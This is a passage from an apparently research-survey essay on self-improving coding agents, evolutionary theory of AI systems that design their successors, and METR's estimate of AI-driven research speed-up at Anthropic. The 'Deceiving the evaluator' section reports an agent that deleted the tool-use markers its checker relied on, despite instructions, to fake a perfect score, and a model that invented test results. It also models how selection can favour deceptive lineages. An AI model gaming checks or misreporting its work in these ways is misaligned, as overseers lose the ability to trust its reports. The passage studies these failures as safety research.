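The difference in hours is much larger. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 2.4 times fewer hours than the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench and 6.9 times fewer on Polyglot. Some of that saving comes from better scheduling, because it also starts a new job on a processor as soon as the last one ends. Task attempts are closer to trials in the evolutionary sense, and with the same number of attempts the Huxley-Gödel Machine gained 16.7 points, a quarter more than the Darwin Gödel Machine's 13.3.

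A larger run gives firmer evidence that the agents improved, though it included no rival system. With 8,000 attempts on all 500 tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the score of an agent using GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested the winner on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, leaving out the 93 tasks that also appear in the first set. It solved 40.1% of the remaining 207, while its original ancestor solved 34.8% and SWE-agent, a leading harness designed by people, solved 39.6% with the same model. Most of the improvement carried over to unfamiliar tasks. The lead over SWE-agent was a single task, so the evolved and human-designed harnesses performed about equally well.

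As in the Darwin Gödel Machine, the models' weights stayed fixed.

### A theory of AI systems that design their successors

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) examines what would happen if such a process continued for many generations. It starts from the biological theory of natural selection, in which fitness means reproductive success. In 1930 the geneticist Ronald Fisher proved that, without mutation, average fitness can only rise. In a version of his result with separate generations, the rise equals the variance of fitness divided by its average. For example, if half of a population has fitness 1 and half has fitness 2, the average is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25. The average rises by 0.17 in the next generation, because the fitter type then makes up two thirds of the population.

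With mutation, this guarantee disappears. Harris illustrates this with a fitness peak, a best genotype surrounded by worse ones. If the peak is narrow, most mutants fall off it, and a population on a lower but broader peak can grow faster. If mutations can shift ten independent traits, a population on a peak ten times as wide as a typical mutation grows at 61% of the rate its best member could achieve, compared with 0.8% on a peak only as wide as a typical mutation. The narrow peak would have to be about 75 times as high for its population to grow faster. Experiments with viruses have confirmed that populations on lower, broader peaks can win, which is another way robustness helps over many generations.

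Mutations usually change an organism slightly, and later mutations can reverse them, while an AI system might design a successor that has little in common with it. Harris therefore represents AI evolution as an endless branching tree in which lineages never return to an earlier point. Each point is a program, with branches to the successors it might design, each with a certain probability. People do not control which designs a program proposes, but they decide its fitness, which is the amount of computing power its descendants receive. Fitness therefore need not match ability, although people could base it on a test.

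A lineage's total computing is multiplied each generation by the average fitness of its current members. Starting from one unit, let *Z*(*s*) be the total after *s* generations. The lineage exponent is the value that

*Z*(*s*)^(1/*s*)

approaches as *s* grows, if it settles down at all. It is the lineage's average growth factor per generation over the long run.

An example shows why this can matter more than a program's own fitness. Lineages A and B both start with one unit of computing. The founder of A has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, so they only maintain their numbers. In B, every program has a fitness of 1.5.

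| Generation | Size of A | Size of B | B's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 3 | 2.25 | 43% |
| 3 | 3 | 3.4 | 53% |
| 5 | 3 | 7.6 | 72% |
| 10 | 3 | 57.7 | 95% |

A is twice as large as B after one generation, but B overtakes it in the third and is 19 times as large after ten. A's lineage exponent is 1, because its single burst of growth matters less and less over time, while B's is 1.5. Keeping only the larger lineage after one or two generations would discard the better one.

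The lineage exponent and clade metaproductivity are both measures of an agent's descendants. Metaproductivity measures how good the best single descendant found by a limited search will be, which is what an engineer who wants one good agent needs to know. The exponent measures how fast the whole lineage grows, with no time limit.

A child's lineage exponent cannot be higher than its parent's, because the child's descendants also belong to the parent's lineage. When all the exponents exist, any branch whose exponent is lower than the original program's eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population.

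### When fitness rises

Harris shows that, in the model, AI systems that design their successors are not guaranteed to get better. If each program designs exactly one successor, and each successor is slightly less fit than its designer, there are no alternatives to select from and fitness can fall to zero. Foresight would make this less likely in practice, but a designer that misjudges its own designs could still start a line of programs that declines in fitness.

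Harris then looks for conditions that rule out such a decline. One possible requirement is that every program has at least some fixed probability *η* (eta) of producing a successor at least as fit as itself. Long-run average growth is then at least *η* times the highest reachable fitness, but average fitness can still fluctuate indefinitely.

A stricter condition, which Harris calls *η*-locking, is enough. Every program must have at least a probability *η* of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and produces only further copies of itself. If there is also an upper limit on fitness, average fitness converges to the highest value that the original program's descendants can reach. Suppose this value is 2 and *η* is 10%. Locked copies of a program with this fitness double in every generation. On average, at most 90% of an unlocked program's offspring are also unlocked, so the number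 of unlocked programs grows by a factor of at most 1.8. After 50 generations, the ratio of locked copies to unlocked programs has grown by a factor of nearly 200.

Exact copying makes this condition easier to meet for software than for organisms. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive already keeps every working agent unchanged, but it doesn't give the stored agents a growing share of the computing, so Harris's theorem does not apply directly. A benchmark score also meets the requirement of an upper limit, since no agent can solve more than 100% of the tasks. Without a limit, *η*-locking is not enough, because new programs can keep appearing with such high fitness that their offspring far outnumber all the earlier locked copies, and many of those offspring may be very unfit.

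Even when fitness converges, the result is only as good as the measure of fitness. If one badly misaligned program could cause a catastrophe, the harm from a small remaining share of such programs might outweigh everything the others contribute.

### Deceiving the evaluator

People who allocate computing may reward a program for seeming capable as well as for being capable. Harris models this by adding two contributions:

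fitness = contribution of real capability + contribution of deceiving evaluators.

With *η*-locking and an upper limit on fitness, the contributions of capability and deception both converge to their highest reachable values, because their sum can reach its maximum only if both do. Suppose capability can contribute at most 10 and deception at most 2. A lineage with the full amount of both grows by a factor of 12 per generation, and an equally capable but honest lineage grows by a factor of 10. If they start at the same size, the deceptive lineage is 38 times as large after twenty generations. Even a small reward for deception is therefore enough for deceptive lineages to far outnumber honest ones if selection continues for long.

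The proof assumes that a program can inherit any combination of the two traits and that being deceptive does not make it worse at designing capable successors. If deception took effort away from real work, the result could be different. The proof also requires deception to bring a positive reward on average, so evaluators could reverse the result by catching it often enough and withdrawing computing.

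Harris concludes that it may help to base reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, because a program then gains nothing by appearing useful to people. He admits that programs could still exploit flaws in the criteria.

Zhang and colleagues saw this happen in a smaller experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine. When its input became very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and invented the results without running the tool. In one case it reported that six tests had passed, although it had not run them. The researchers set the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce this behaviour. Their harness inserted special markers whenever an agent used a tool, and an automatic checker treated any of those markers in the model's own text as a sign of an invented result.

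One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after two edits in its lineage. It removed the code that recorded the markers, despite an instruction not to change the markers, so the checker had nothing to find. The best agent that did not cheat scored 1.67. The researchers hid the checker's code from the agents while the agents edited themselves. Such cheating was more frequent when the code was visible.

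The search rewarded cheating even though no person was judging the agents, so removing human judgment does not stop a search from rewarding the wrong thing. The cheating was visible in the edited code but not in the score. People who read the code can therefore catch problems that an automatic test misses, but if they also decide which agents reproduce, agents whose code merely looks honest gain an advantage. An evaluator has to weigh the risk that agents will exploit the test against the risk that they will fool the people judging them.

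Harris's model leaves out much that could change these results. Its programs do not communicate, respond to people's behaviour or adapt their designs to their competitors'. As in MacKay's asexual population, lineages never rejoin, so programs cannot recombine or reuse code from other lineages.

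## Self-rewriting agents given modules, exchange between lineages and a moving test

Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine edit their harnesses without fixed boundaries between parts, learn only from their own lineage and face the same test throughout. Three systems from 2026 each change one of these conditions while leaving the model's weights unchanged. They are therefore rough experiments on three factors that biologists link to evolvability: modularity, recombination and changing environments.

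### Five modules that evolve separately

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ModularRSI*, began with Terminus-2, a harness for agents that work through a command line, and reorganised its code into five modules:

- The agent loop controls the order of steps and recovery from errors.
- Tool use converts the model's replies into commands and runs them.
- Observation management filters the output of those commands.
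- Context management stores and compresses the earlier conversation.
- Task completion detection checks whether the work is finished.

Each module evolved in its own lineage from the same starting harness. An agent attempted each training task three times and compared its successes and failures on that task. It could then edit only that lineage's module, and it gave priority to problems that appeared in many tasks. New code had to pass an automatic check, a review for tricks that help only on particular tasks, and a trial run on two tasks. If it failed any of these, the system restored the old code.

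After three rounds, Wu and colleagues combined the five modules. Modules that evolved separately may duplicate or contradict one another, so the agent spent one more round finding these problems and adjusting how the modules worked together.

They compared this procedure with two others with the same total budget of 16 rounds. In one, the agent could edit anything in the harness, and in the other it edited all five modules jointly. The final test was TerminalBench 2.0, whose 89 command-line tasks were not used during the evolution. Each harness attempted every task three times with the same model, which made 267 runs per harness.

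| Method | Score | Successful runs | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved all three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evolution | 47.57% | 127 | 52 | 27 |
| Unrestricted editing | 46.44% | 124 | 57 | 22 |
| All modules edited jointly | 44.19% | 118 | 55 | 22 |
| Modules evolved separately | 52.43% | 140 | 58 | 32 |

Separate evolution succeeded in 13 more runs than the original harness, while the other two methods succeeded in 3 and 9 fewer. Both of those methods increased the number of tasks solved at least once but reduced the number solved on every attempt. Their edits seem to have made new tasks solvable while making success on others less reliable, as pleiotropy would.

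These differences are small. The original harness had mixed results on 25 tasks, solving them once or twice in three attempts. From this we estimate that chance typically shifts its total by about five runs, and the difference between two harnesses by about seven. The 13-run gain is just under twice that seven-run shift, and the 22-run gap between separate and joint editing is about three times as large as the shift.

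Luck also affects the evolution itself. Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, ran several kinds of search on coding agents twelve times each. Final scores from repeated searches had standard deviations of about 2 to 5 percentage points. Wu and colleagues report only one result for each method, so luck may explain part of the 4.9-point gain of separate evolution over the original harness.

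The two methods differ in the number of successive rounds of editing as well as in the boundaries. Joint editing ran for sixteen rounds, each building on the last, while no separately evolved module went through more than three before the final integration. Mistakes have less time to accumulate over fewer rounds, which might explain part of the advantage of separate evolution.

The modules were not fully independent either. Evolving each one alone raised the score by 5 to 8 runs. If these gains had added up, the combined harness would have gained 31 runs instead of 13. The new observation module alone cut the average number of steps per run from 34.7 to 22.5, but the combined harness averaged 35.6. When Wu and colleagues removed the three checks on the edits, the gain shrank from 13 runs to 2.

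People chose the five modules after studying harness code and records of agents at work. Like the designers of the chess agents with eight fixed modules, they set the boundaries and let evolution improve what was inside. ModularRSI is therefore modest evidence that good boundaries make a harness easier to improve, though the agents did not have to find those boundaries themselves.

### Gains that displace other gains

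Side effects also appear in other systems. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tested four methods of harness evolution on two harnesses and two benchmarks, producing sixteen evolved agents. Each agent ran eight times on every task. Eleven of the sixteen had a higher average success rate than their ancestors, but all sixteen lost some tasks that the ancestor had solved at least once. One agent's average rose by 5.2 points although it lost ten such tasks.

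Some of this turnover is probably luck. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a task has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. Even if its harness never changed, a second set of eight attempts would give the opposite result about half the time. The researchers also found that individually useful changes could lose some of their value when combined, which luck does not explain.

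An obvious remedy is to reject any descendant that loses too much of its parent's ability. *DarwinX* (2026) uses such a rule, along with exchange between lineages specialised in different tasks. The rule prevents losses but can also block progress. *Beneath the Surface* found that stricter admission sometimes discarded useful alternatives, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's winning lineage included two agents that scored below their parents.

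### Learning from another lineage's attempt

In the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines, every new agent has one parent, so the family records form a tree. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, distinguish such trees from graphs, where a new version can draw on several lineages. They give the Mendel Gödel Machine as an example of a graph. It chooses parents in the same way as the Huxley-Gödel Machine but uses three kinds of edit:

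| Kind of edit | What the agent studies | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Clonal mutation | One of its own failures | A cause it can fix |
| Reaction-norm mutation | Its own attempts at different tasks | A weakness that recurs |
| Cross-lineage hybridization | Its own attempt and another lineage's attempt at the same task | A behaviour worth adopting |

The second name comes from biology, where a reaction norm describes the traits one genotype produces in different environments. The third kind of edit is the one that allows exchange between lineages. The failing agent reads a record of what the other agent did and writes its own version of the useful behaviour instead of copying code. This is more like one potter learning by watching another than like sexual recombination, and it reduces the risk that borrowed code won't work in the agent that receives it.

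The comparisons use records of tests the system has already run, so they need no extra trials, but two lineages must have attempted the same task. To make this more likely, the system favours tasks that at least one agent has failed.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* explains the expected benefit with a model. An agent has *L* capabilities, of which *d* are faulty, and each task requires *k* of them, chosen at random. The agent succeeds only if all *k* work, so its chance of success is

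((*L* − *d*)/*L*)^*k*.

If an agent has 100 capabilities, 20 of them faulty, and each task needs three, the chance that all three work is 0.8³, or 51%. Repairing ten faults raises it to 73%, and repairing eighteen to 94%.

The agent cannot see which of its capabilities are faulty. If it fails a task because one of the three required capabilities is faulty, a random guess finds the fault a third of the time. But if an agent from another lineage solves the same task, any of the three capabilities that the two agents share must work. If they share two, the fault must be in the third. Comparing results across lineages therefore raises the chance that an edit helps, without adding any trials.

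Like MacKay's model of sexual populations, this one assumes that each part is good or bad regardless of the others, but real harness edits can interfere with one another. The model also assumes that the comparison is sound, but a language model may misidentify why the other agent succeeded. In simulations where comparison did not improve the diagnosis, the Mendel Gödel Machine did no better than the Huxley-Gödel Machine.

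The researchers tested both systems on a subset of the Polyglot programming exercises, using a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The subset nominally has 60 tasks, but the reported percentages fit 59. The researchers limited each search to 200 task attempts. They also ran two versions of the Mendel Gödel Machine with one kind of edit removed.

| Version | Polyglot score | Tasks solved, of 59 |
|---|---|---|
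| Starting agent | 50.8% | 30 |
| Mendel without exchange between lineages | 74.6% | 44 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 77.9% | 46 |
| Mendel without comparison across tasks | 79.7% | 47 |
| Full Mendel Gödel Machine | 93.2% | 55 |

The final agent scored 93.3% on all 225 Polyglot tasks. With the same number of trials, the full system gained 25 tasks on the subset and the Huxley-Gödel Machine gained 16, so the full system's gain per trial was more than 50% larger.

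Without exchange between lineages, the system solved 11 fewer tasks, the largest drop in the experiment. This fits the biological prediction that combining discoveries from several lineages speeds up improvement. However, compared with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, the version with exchange but no comparison across tasks solved only one more task, and the version with comparison but no exchange solved two fewer. Either the two kinds of edit help mainly in combination, or the full system had a lucky run. The researchers acknowledge that limited resources allowed them to repeat few searches.

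The advantage was smaller on SWE-bench, the collection of real software problems, where the full system solved 47 of 60 tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine 44 and the starting agent 41. But the harness that the full system evolved on Polyglot also helped on a subset of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that it had not evolved on. It raised the score from 16.7% to 26.7%, whereas the Huxley-Gödel Machine's Polyglot harness lowered it to 13.3%.

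### Discoveries stranded in separate lineages

Exchange can help only if different lineages have learned different things. *The View from Nowhere* (2026) measures this by comparing the tasks a whole population can solve with those its best agent can solve. The gap consists of discoveries that no single agent has yet combined, like helpful mutations in separate lines of Lenski's bacteria.

The paper also describes a search that draws on information from the whole population. Its agents solved 72.1% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and 96.7% of the 225 Polyglot tasks. These scores were 3.2 and 5.9 points higher than those of an earlier method, Group-Evolving Agents, in which only a small group of parents share their records. The new search reduced the gap between the population and its best agent by 30% on SWE-bench and almost closed it on Polyglot. The comparison supports wider exchange over narrower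 exchange, but it does not include a search with no exchange.

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines changes to an agent's code without testing them on tasks to see which work. The agent lists weaknesses in its code and writes a separate altered version to address each one. It then reads all the versions, looks for changes that conflict or overlap, and rewrites a compatible set into a single descendant. Automatic checks confirm only that the descendant runs properly.

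On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, this raised the score from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines reached 86.7% and 88.3% from the same start, a lead of less than two tasks, but took 8.8 and 3.2 times as long. When Ren, Rong and colleagues removed the automatic checks, performance collapsed. A language model can evidently judge many changes to a harness by reading them, as long as automatic checks screen out broken code. But an agent that only reads its changes cannot discover that a sensible-looking one makes its work worse.

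### A test that changes with the agent

A fixed test stops guiding the search once most agents pass it. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in which AI agents wrote scientific papers for a fixed AI reviewer. By the end of the search, the reviewer accepted all 75 papers in the set used for selection, so its verdicts could no longer be used to tell which writer was better.

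Their system also improves the reviewer. It is named after the Red Queen hypothesis, the biologist Leigh Van Valen's 1973 proposal that species have to keep adapting because the species around them adapt too.

If the standard changed constantly, a higher score would no longer mean a better agent. The search therefore runs in periods, and during each period one fixed evaluator grades every agent while the search produces possible replacements for it. At the end of the period, the search compares the evaluator with these replacements on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers. For paper reviewers, the examples are real papers that people accepted or rejected.

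The comparison uses a cautious estimate of accuracy, low enough that the true value is probably higher. An evaluator that gets 8 of 10 examples right scores 53%, and one that gets 75 of 100 right scores about 67%. The second would win because its record is less likely to be due to luck.

When a new evaluator takes over, the system deletes the previous evaluator's scores. In an experiment that kept the old scores, a new evaluator barely changed the ranking of the agents. Deleting scores means grading some old work again, so the system doubles the interval between replacements each time. In a search with 1,000 evaluations, regrading everything at each replacement would take fewer than 2,000 further gradings. If the evaluator could change after every evaluation, regrading could take about 500,000.

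### What the moving test achieved

Iacob and colleagues compared their system with a Huxley-style search that used a fixed test. Each range in the table runs from the result for an agent found with comparatively little search to the result for the best agent found later.

| Task | Fixed test | Changing test |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE programming tasks | 21 of 28 (75.0%) | 23 of 28 (82.1%) |
| Polyglot exercises | 116 of 166 (69.9%) | 119 of 166 (71.7%) |
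| Papers accepted by AI reviewers | 21.8% | 38.8% to 40.5% |
| Average grade for mathematical proofs, out of 7 | 3.73 | 3.73 to 4.33 |
| Simulated robot's jump height, in metres | 0.306 | 0.365 |

For the programming tasks, the system added an AI code reviewer to the usual tests. On DeepSWE, the agent found with the changing evaluator led by only two tasks, and finding it took 587 million tokens (the units of text that language models process), compared with 429 million for the fixed test. On Polyglot, the changing evaluator found slightly better agents with 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens.

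Better reviewing probably did not produce the DeepSWE result. Seven different reviewers succeeded the original during that search, and the first six accepted between 82% and 100% of the patches that failed the tests. Only the last clearly distinguished good patches from bad ones, accepting 21% of failing patches and 35% of correct ones, and the winning coder had appeared before it took over. Iacob and colleagues note that 83% of the accepted code changes affected either code shared by the coder and the reviewer or both roles' own code, so work on the reviewer may have improved the coder directly.

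The gain in paper writing is much larger. One of the four AI reviewers on the final panel came from the same search as the writers and might have favoured them. Without that reviewer, the average acceptance rate still rises from 26% to 42% at similar search cost. But no human expert judged the papers, so the result shows that the writers became better at getting papers accepted by AI reviewers, including some that had not reviewed their papers during the search.

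Proof writing improved less. The best agent beat the fixed-test agent on average grade, but a human-designed system produced more fully correct proofs (55.0% against 48.3%). Without the grader that had evolved alongside the agent, the two systems' average grades were almost equal.

The robot experiment is the closest to Kashtan and Alon's work with changing goals. Agents wrote the reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements during training. In one version the task was always to walk across open ground, while the other added trials with increasingly wide obstacles in later periods. The final test was to write reward functions for jumping, which neither version had included. All five searches with changing tasks produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of the five with a fixed task. Walking remained part of every goal, as the XOR problems did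 for Kashtan and Alon's circuits. Iacob and colleagues did not check whether the evolved code had become more modular.

### How an agent and its evaluator can drift together

Suppose a writer learns to sound confident, and the search then favours reviewers that reward confidence. The writer's scores would rise while its papers got worse, and neither would show any sign of trouble. The anchor is meant to prevent this, because a reviewer cannot replace another just by agreeing with the writers.

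The protection has a definite limit. If every estimate of an evaluator's accuracy on the anchor is within *η* (eta) of the true value, then

accuracy of the new evaluator ≥ accuracy of the old one − 2*η*.

With errors of up to 3 percentage points, a replacement could lower accuracy by at most 6 percentage points. This guarantee covers only the kinds of examples in the anchor. If human reviewers made biased decisions about the original papers, the AI reviewers can inherit the bias.

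An anchor of human-written papers also gives a reviewer little guidance on judging AI-written ones. The reviewer from the fixed-test search accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. To correct this, Iacob and colleagues collected the AI papers that an outgoing reviewer had accepted and rewarded its possible successors for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of each kind, but its accuracy on human papers was 80%, compared with 88% for the lenient reviewer. Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the papers are equally good, though, and nobody had established that the accepted AI papers deserved rejection.

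In their plain-language account of the system, Iacob and colleagues suggest using the anchor as a guardrail and adding other goals on top of it. The added goals could take evaluators beyond what the anchor measures, but they also give up some of its protection. The code that runs the tests needs protection too. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) warns that an agent able to rewrite its whole harness can interfere with how the system runs, scores and selects variants. The Red Queen Gödel Machine keeps the code for scoring and coordination out of the agents' reach.

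### Cheaper evaluation

Evaluation is the main expense in these searches. Testing agents for selection used 65% to 70% of the Red Queen Gödel Machine's tokens. In the paper-reviewing task, Iacob and colleagues cut the search cost about thirteenfold, with little loss of accuracy, by using an expensive model to edit the agents and a cheap one to do the reviewing. In the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis*, Nicholas Lane, one of the researchers, calls the result narrow.

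*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) reduced the cost by having a language model compare new harnesses in pairs before testing them. Ten comparisons cost about 44 cents, while a test on 50 Polyglot tasks cost $6. After 30 steps, the best agent scored 35.1% on the full benchmark, and three further searches gave between 32.0% and 35.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine had reached 30.7% after 80 steps. The two systems used different models to write the edits, which may explain part of the difference.

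### Checks by other researchers

Darzi and colleagues partly replicated the Huxley-Gödel Machine in twelve-run experiments. They applied its method of choosing parents to a simpler harness and tested the results on tasks kept out of the search. The average Polyglot score rose from 57.4% to 64.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 22.0% to 25.7% with the older GPT-4o. Harness evolution therefore works outside the original laboratory, but these gains are far smaller than the Mendel Gödel Machine's.

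*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) made a tougher comparison, giving the original agent the same amount of computing to use on extra attempts at each task. According to the survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), the evolved harnesses did not consistently beat this kind of simple search on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and they generalised little to new tasks. The sixteen agents in *Beneath the Surface* did somewhat better on new tasks, where ten beat their ancestors. However, eight of the eleven agents with higher average success also cost more per attempt.

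None of these checks repeats the experiments with modules, exchange between lineages or changing evaluators. The biological prediction with the most independent support is that the best performer need not be the best parent. *Beneath the Surface* took four pools of existing agents and used the same procedure to produce descendants from different members. The agent with the highest score did not yield the largest average improvement in any of the four pools. This agrees with the Huxley-Gödel Machine's correlations and with the results Woods and colleagues got when they replayed the evolution of bacteria.

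The evidence for exchange between lineages is promising because the effect on Polyglot was large, but establishing its cause will take repeated trials. The case for modules rests on a small difference. Changing the test clearly helps when the old evaluator accepts everything, but the programming results do not show that a better evaluator caused the gain.

### From harnesses to weights

All these systems make better use of a model's abilities without changing the model. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that evolved harnesses mostly corrected execution mistakes on tasks the model was capable of doing. Where the model made few such mistakes, the harnesses produced almost no gain.

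*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* found the same limit in text-based games. Evolving the harness raised progress by 39 percentage points in BabyAI, where an agent follows simple instructions, and by 33 in Crafter, a survival game. It did not help in NetHack, which was too difficult for the underlying model. When every attempt fails, the search also has little basis for selection, so weak feedback can add to the effect of a weak model.

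Separate modules are the hardest of the three properties to reproduce in weights, because weights have no clear boundaries between skills. Even an adapter may affect many skills at once.

Learning from another lineage has a closer equivalent in distillation, where a model trains on another model's successful attempts. This can still damage older skills, whereas a programmer can read a harness edit and remove it. Changing the evaluator is easiest to transfer because an evaluator needs only the model's answers, but improving the weights in response takes further training.

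The cost of a trial also limits the comparison. In the search by Fu and colleagues, writing a new harness cost about 12 cents and testing it on 50 tasks cost $6. An agent that edits a training recipe also works with readable, partly modular code, but it has to train a model to test a change.

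## Research by AI agents at the leading laboratories: speed, variety and code quality

Agents at the leading laboratories now work on training code as well as harnesses. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, based on the company's internal records, reports that as of May 2026 its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. The share was in the low single digits before the coding agent Claude Code launched in February 2025. People still set the goals but often leave the method to the agent. In research, Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but Anthropic still sees a large gap in its ability to choose which goals to pursue.

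A laboratory that uses AI agents for research can improve faster without becoming more evolvable. If it runs ten times as many trials and improves twice as fast, each trial produces a fifth as much improvement as it did when people did all the work.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a small METR team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, spent 12 August to 29 October at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the scores covered unreleased models, although METR did not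 have unrestricted access to them.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The researchers compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Index scores, main analysis | 1.9× (95% confidence interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
| Index scores, other ways of analysing them | 1.1× to 2.9× |
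| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2×, though 1.3× or 3× would not surprise it |

The overall judgement compares Anthropic's current pace on well-specified tasks with its pace between March 2024 and October 2025. METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would exaggerate the recent jump, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

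Outsiders who looked only at released models could easily have missed the change. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the public record fits a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the scores of recent internal models, which raise the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

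METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, then without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its earlier rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

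Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this information could accelerate other developers. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts as missing. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, adds in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for crediting most of the speed-up to AI are missing too. The missing information would help separate the effect of better ideas from that of more trials.

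The remaining evidence is mostly about tasks with clear answers. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) report METR's warning that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks, whose results are harder to define. Anthropic's models are also approaching the highest possible scores on many of its benchmarks, so further progress will be harder to detect with those benchmarks.

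### A threshold met in expectation

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and if the increase plausibly comes from AI automating research rather than from more computing or other inputs.

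In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a value above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

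In early November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

Under the policy, expecting a sustained doubling is enough to meet the threshold. That makes sense for a safety threshold, since otherwise it would be met only after the models had already caused the doubling. But the announcement adds little to METR's estimate as evidence about current AI research, because outsiders can't examine the forecasts behind it.

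### More code, more experiments

The clearest effect of AI agents is to increase the number of trials. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code, not their value.

Suppose coding is half of a researcher's job and, all else equal, output grows with the square root of the amount of code. Eight times as much code then makes the researcher about 2.8 times as productive. If half of that code is padding, the real increase is fourfold and the researcher is only twice as productive.

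Employees' own estimates are higher. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the Mythos Preview model as without any AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this would mean AI was as useful as giving every technical employee four hours for each hour worked, at the same productivity and for all activities, including meetings and thinking. The article describes this as very unlikely, and Anthropic also expects the true effect to be somewhat lower than the poll suggests.

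Surveys are weak evidence here. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers thought AI had sped them up by about 20% when it had slowed them down by about the same amount. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one.

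People can also report larger gains in speed than in the value of their work. In another survey, METR (2026) found a median reported speed-up of three times, but a median increase in value of between 1.4 and 2 times. An agent can take only minutes to produce an extra chart or small tool that nobody may have needed.

Controlled trials have become harder to run as agents improve. When METR (2026) repeated its trial with open-source developers, some developers left out the tasks they expected AI to help with most, and the most active AI users tended not to take part. The new estimate of the speedup from AI is therefore probably a lower bound.

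Anthropic's most direct measurement tests how much each new model can speed up code that trains a small model. The company runs the test before each release, and the code must still pass a fixed set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times. The task suits an agent well because each trial takes few resources and the result can be measured by timing the code.

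A more open-ended experiment shows how many trials can lie behind a good result. Anthropic asked agents to find ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. It scored each method by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

share of gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The gap is the difference between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers recovered about 23% of it in roughly a week. The agents designed and ran their own experiments, shared findings with one another and recovered 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing.

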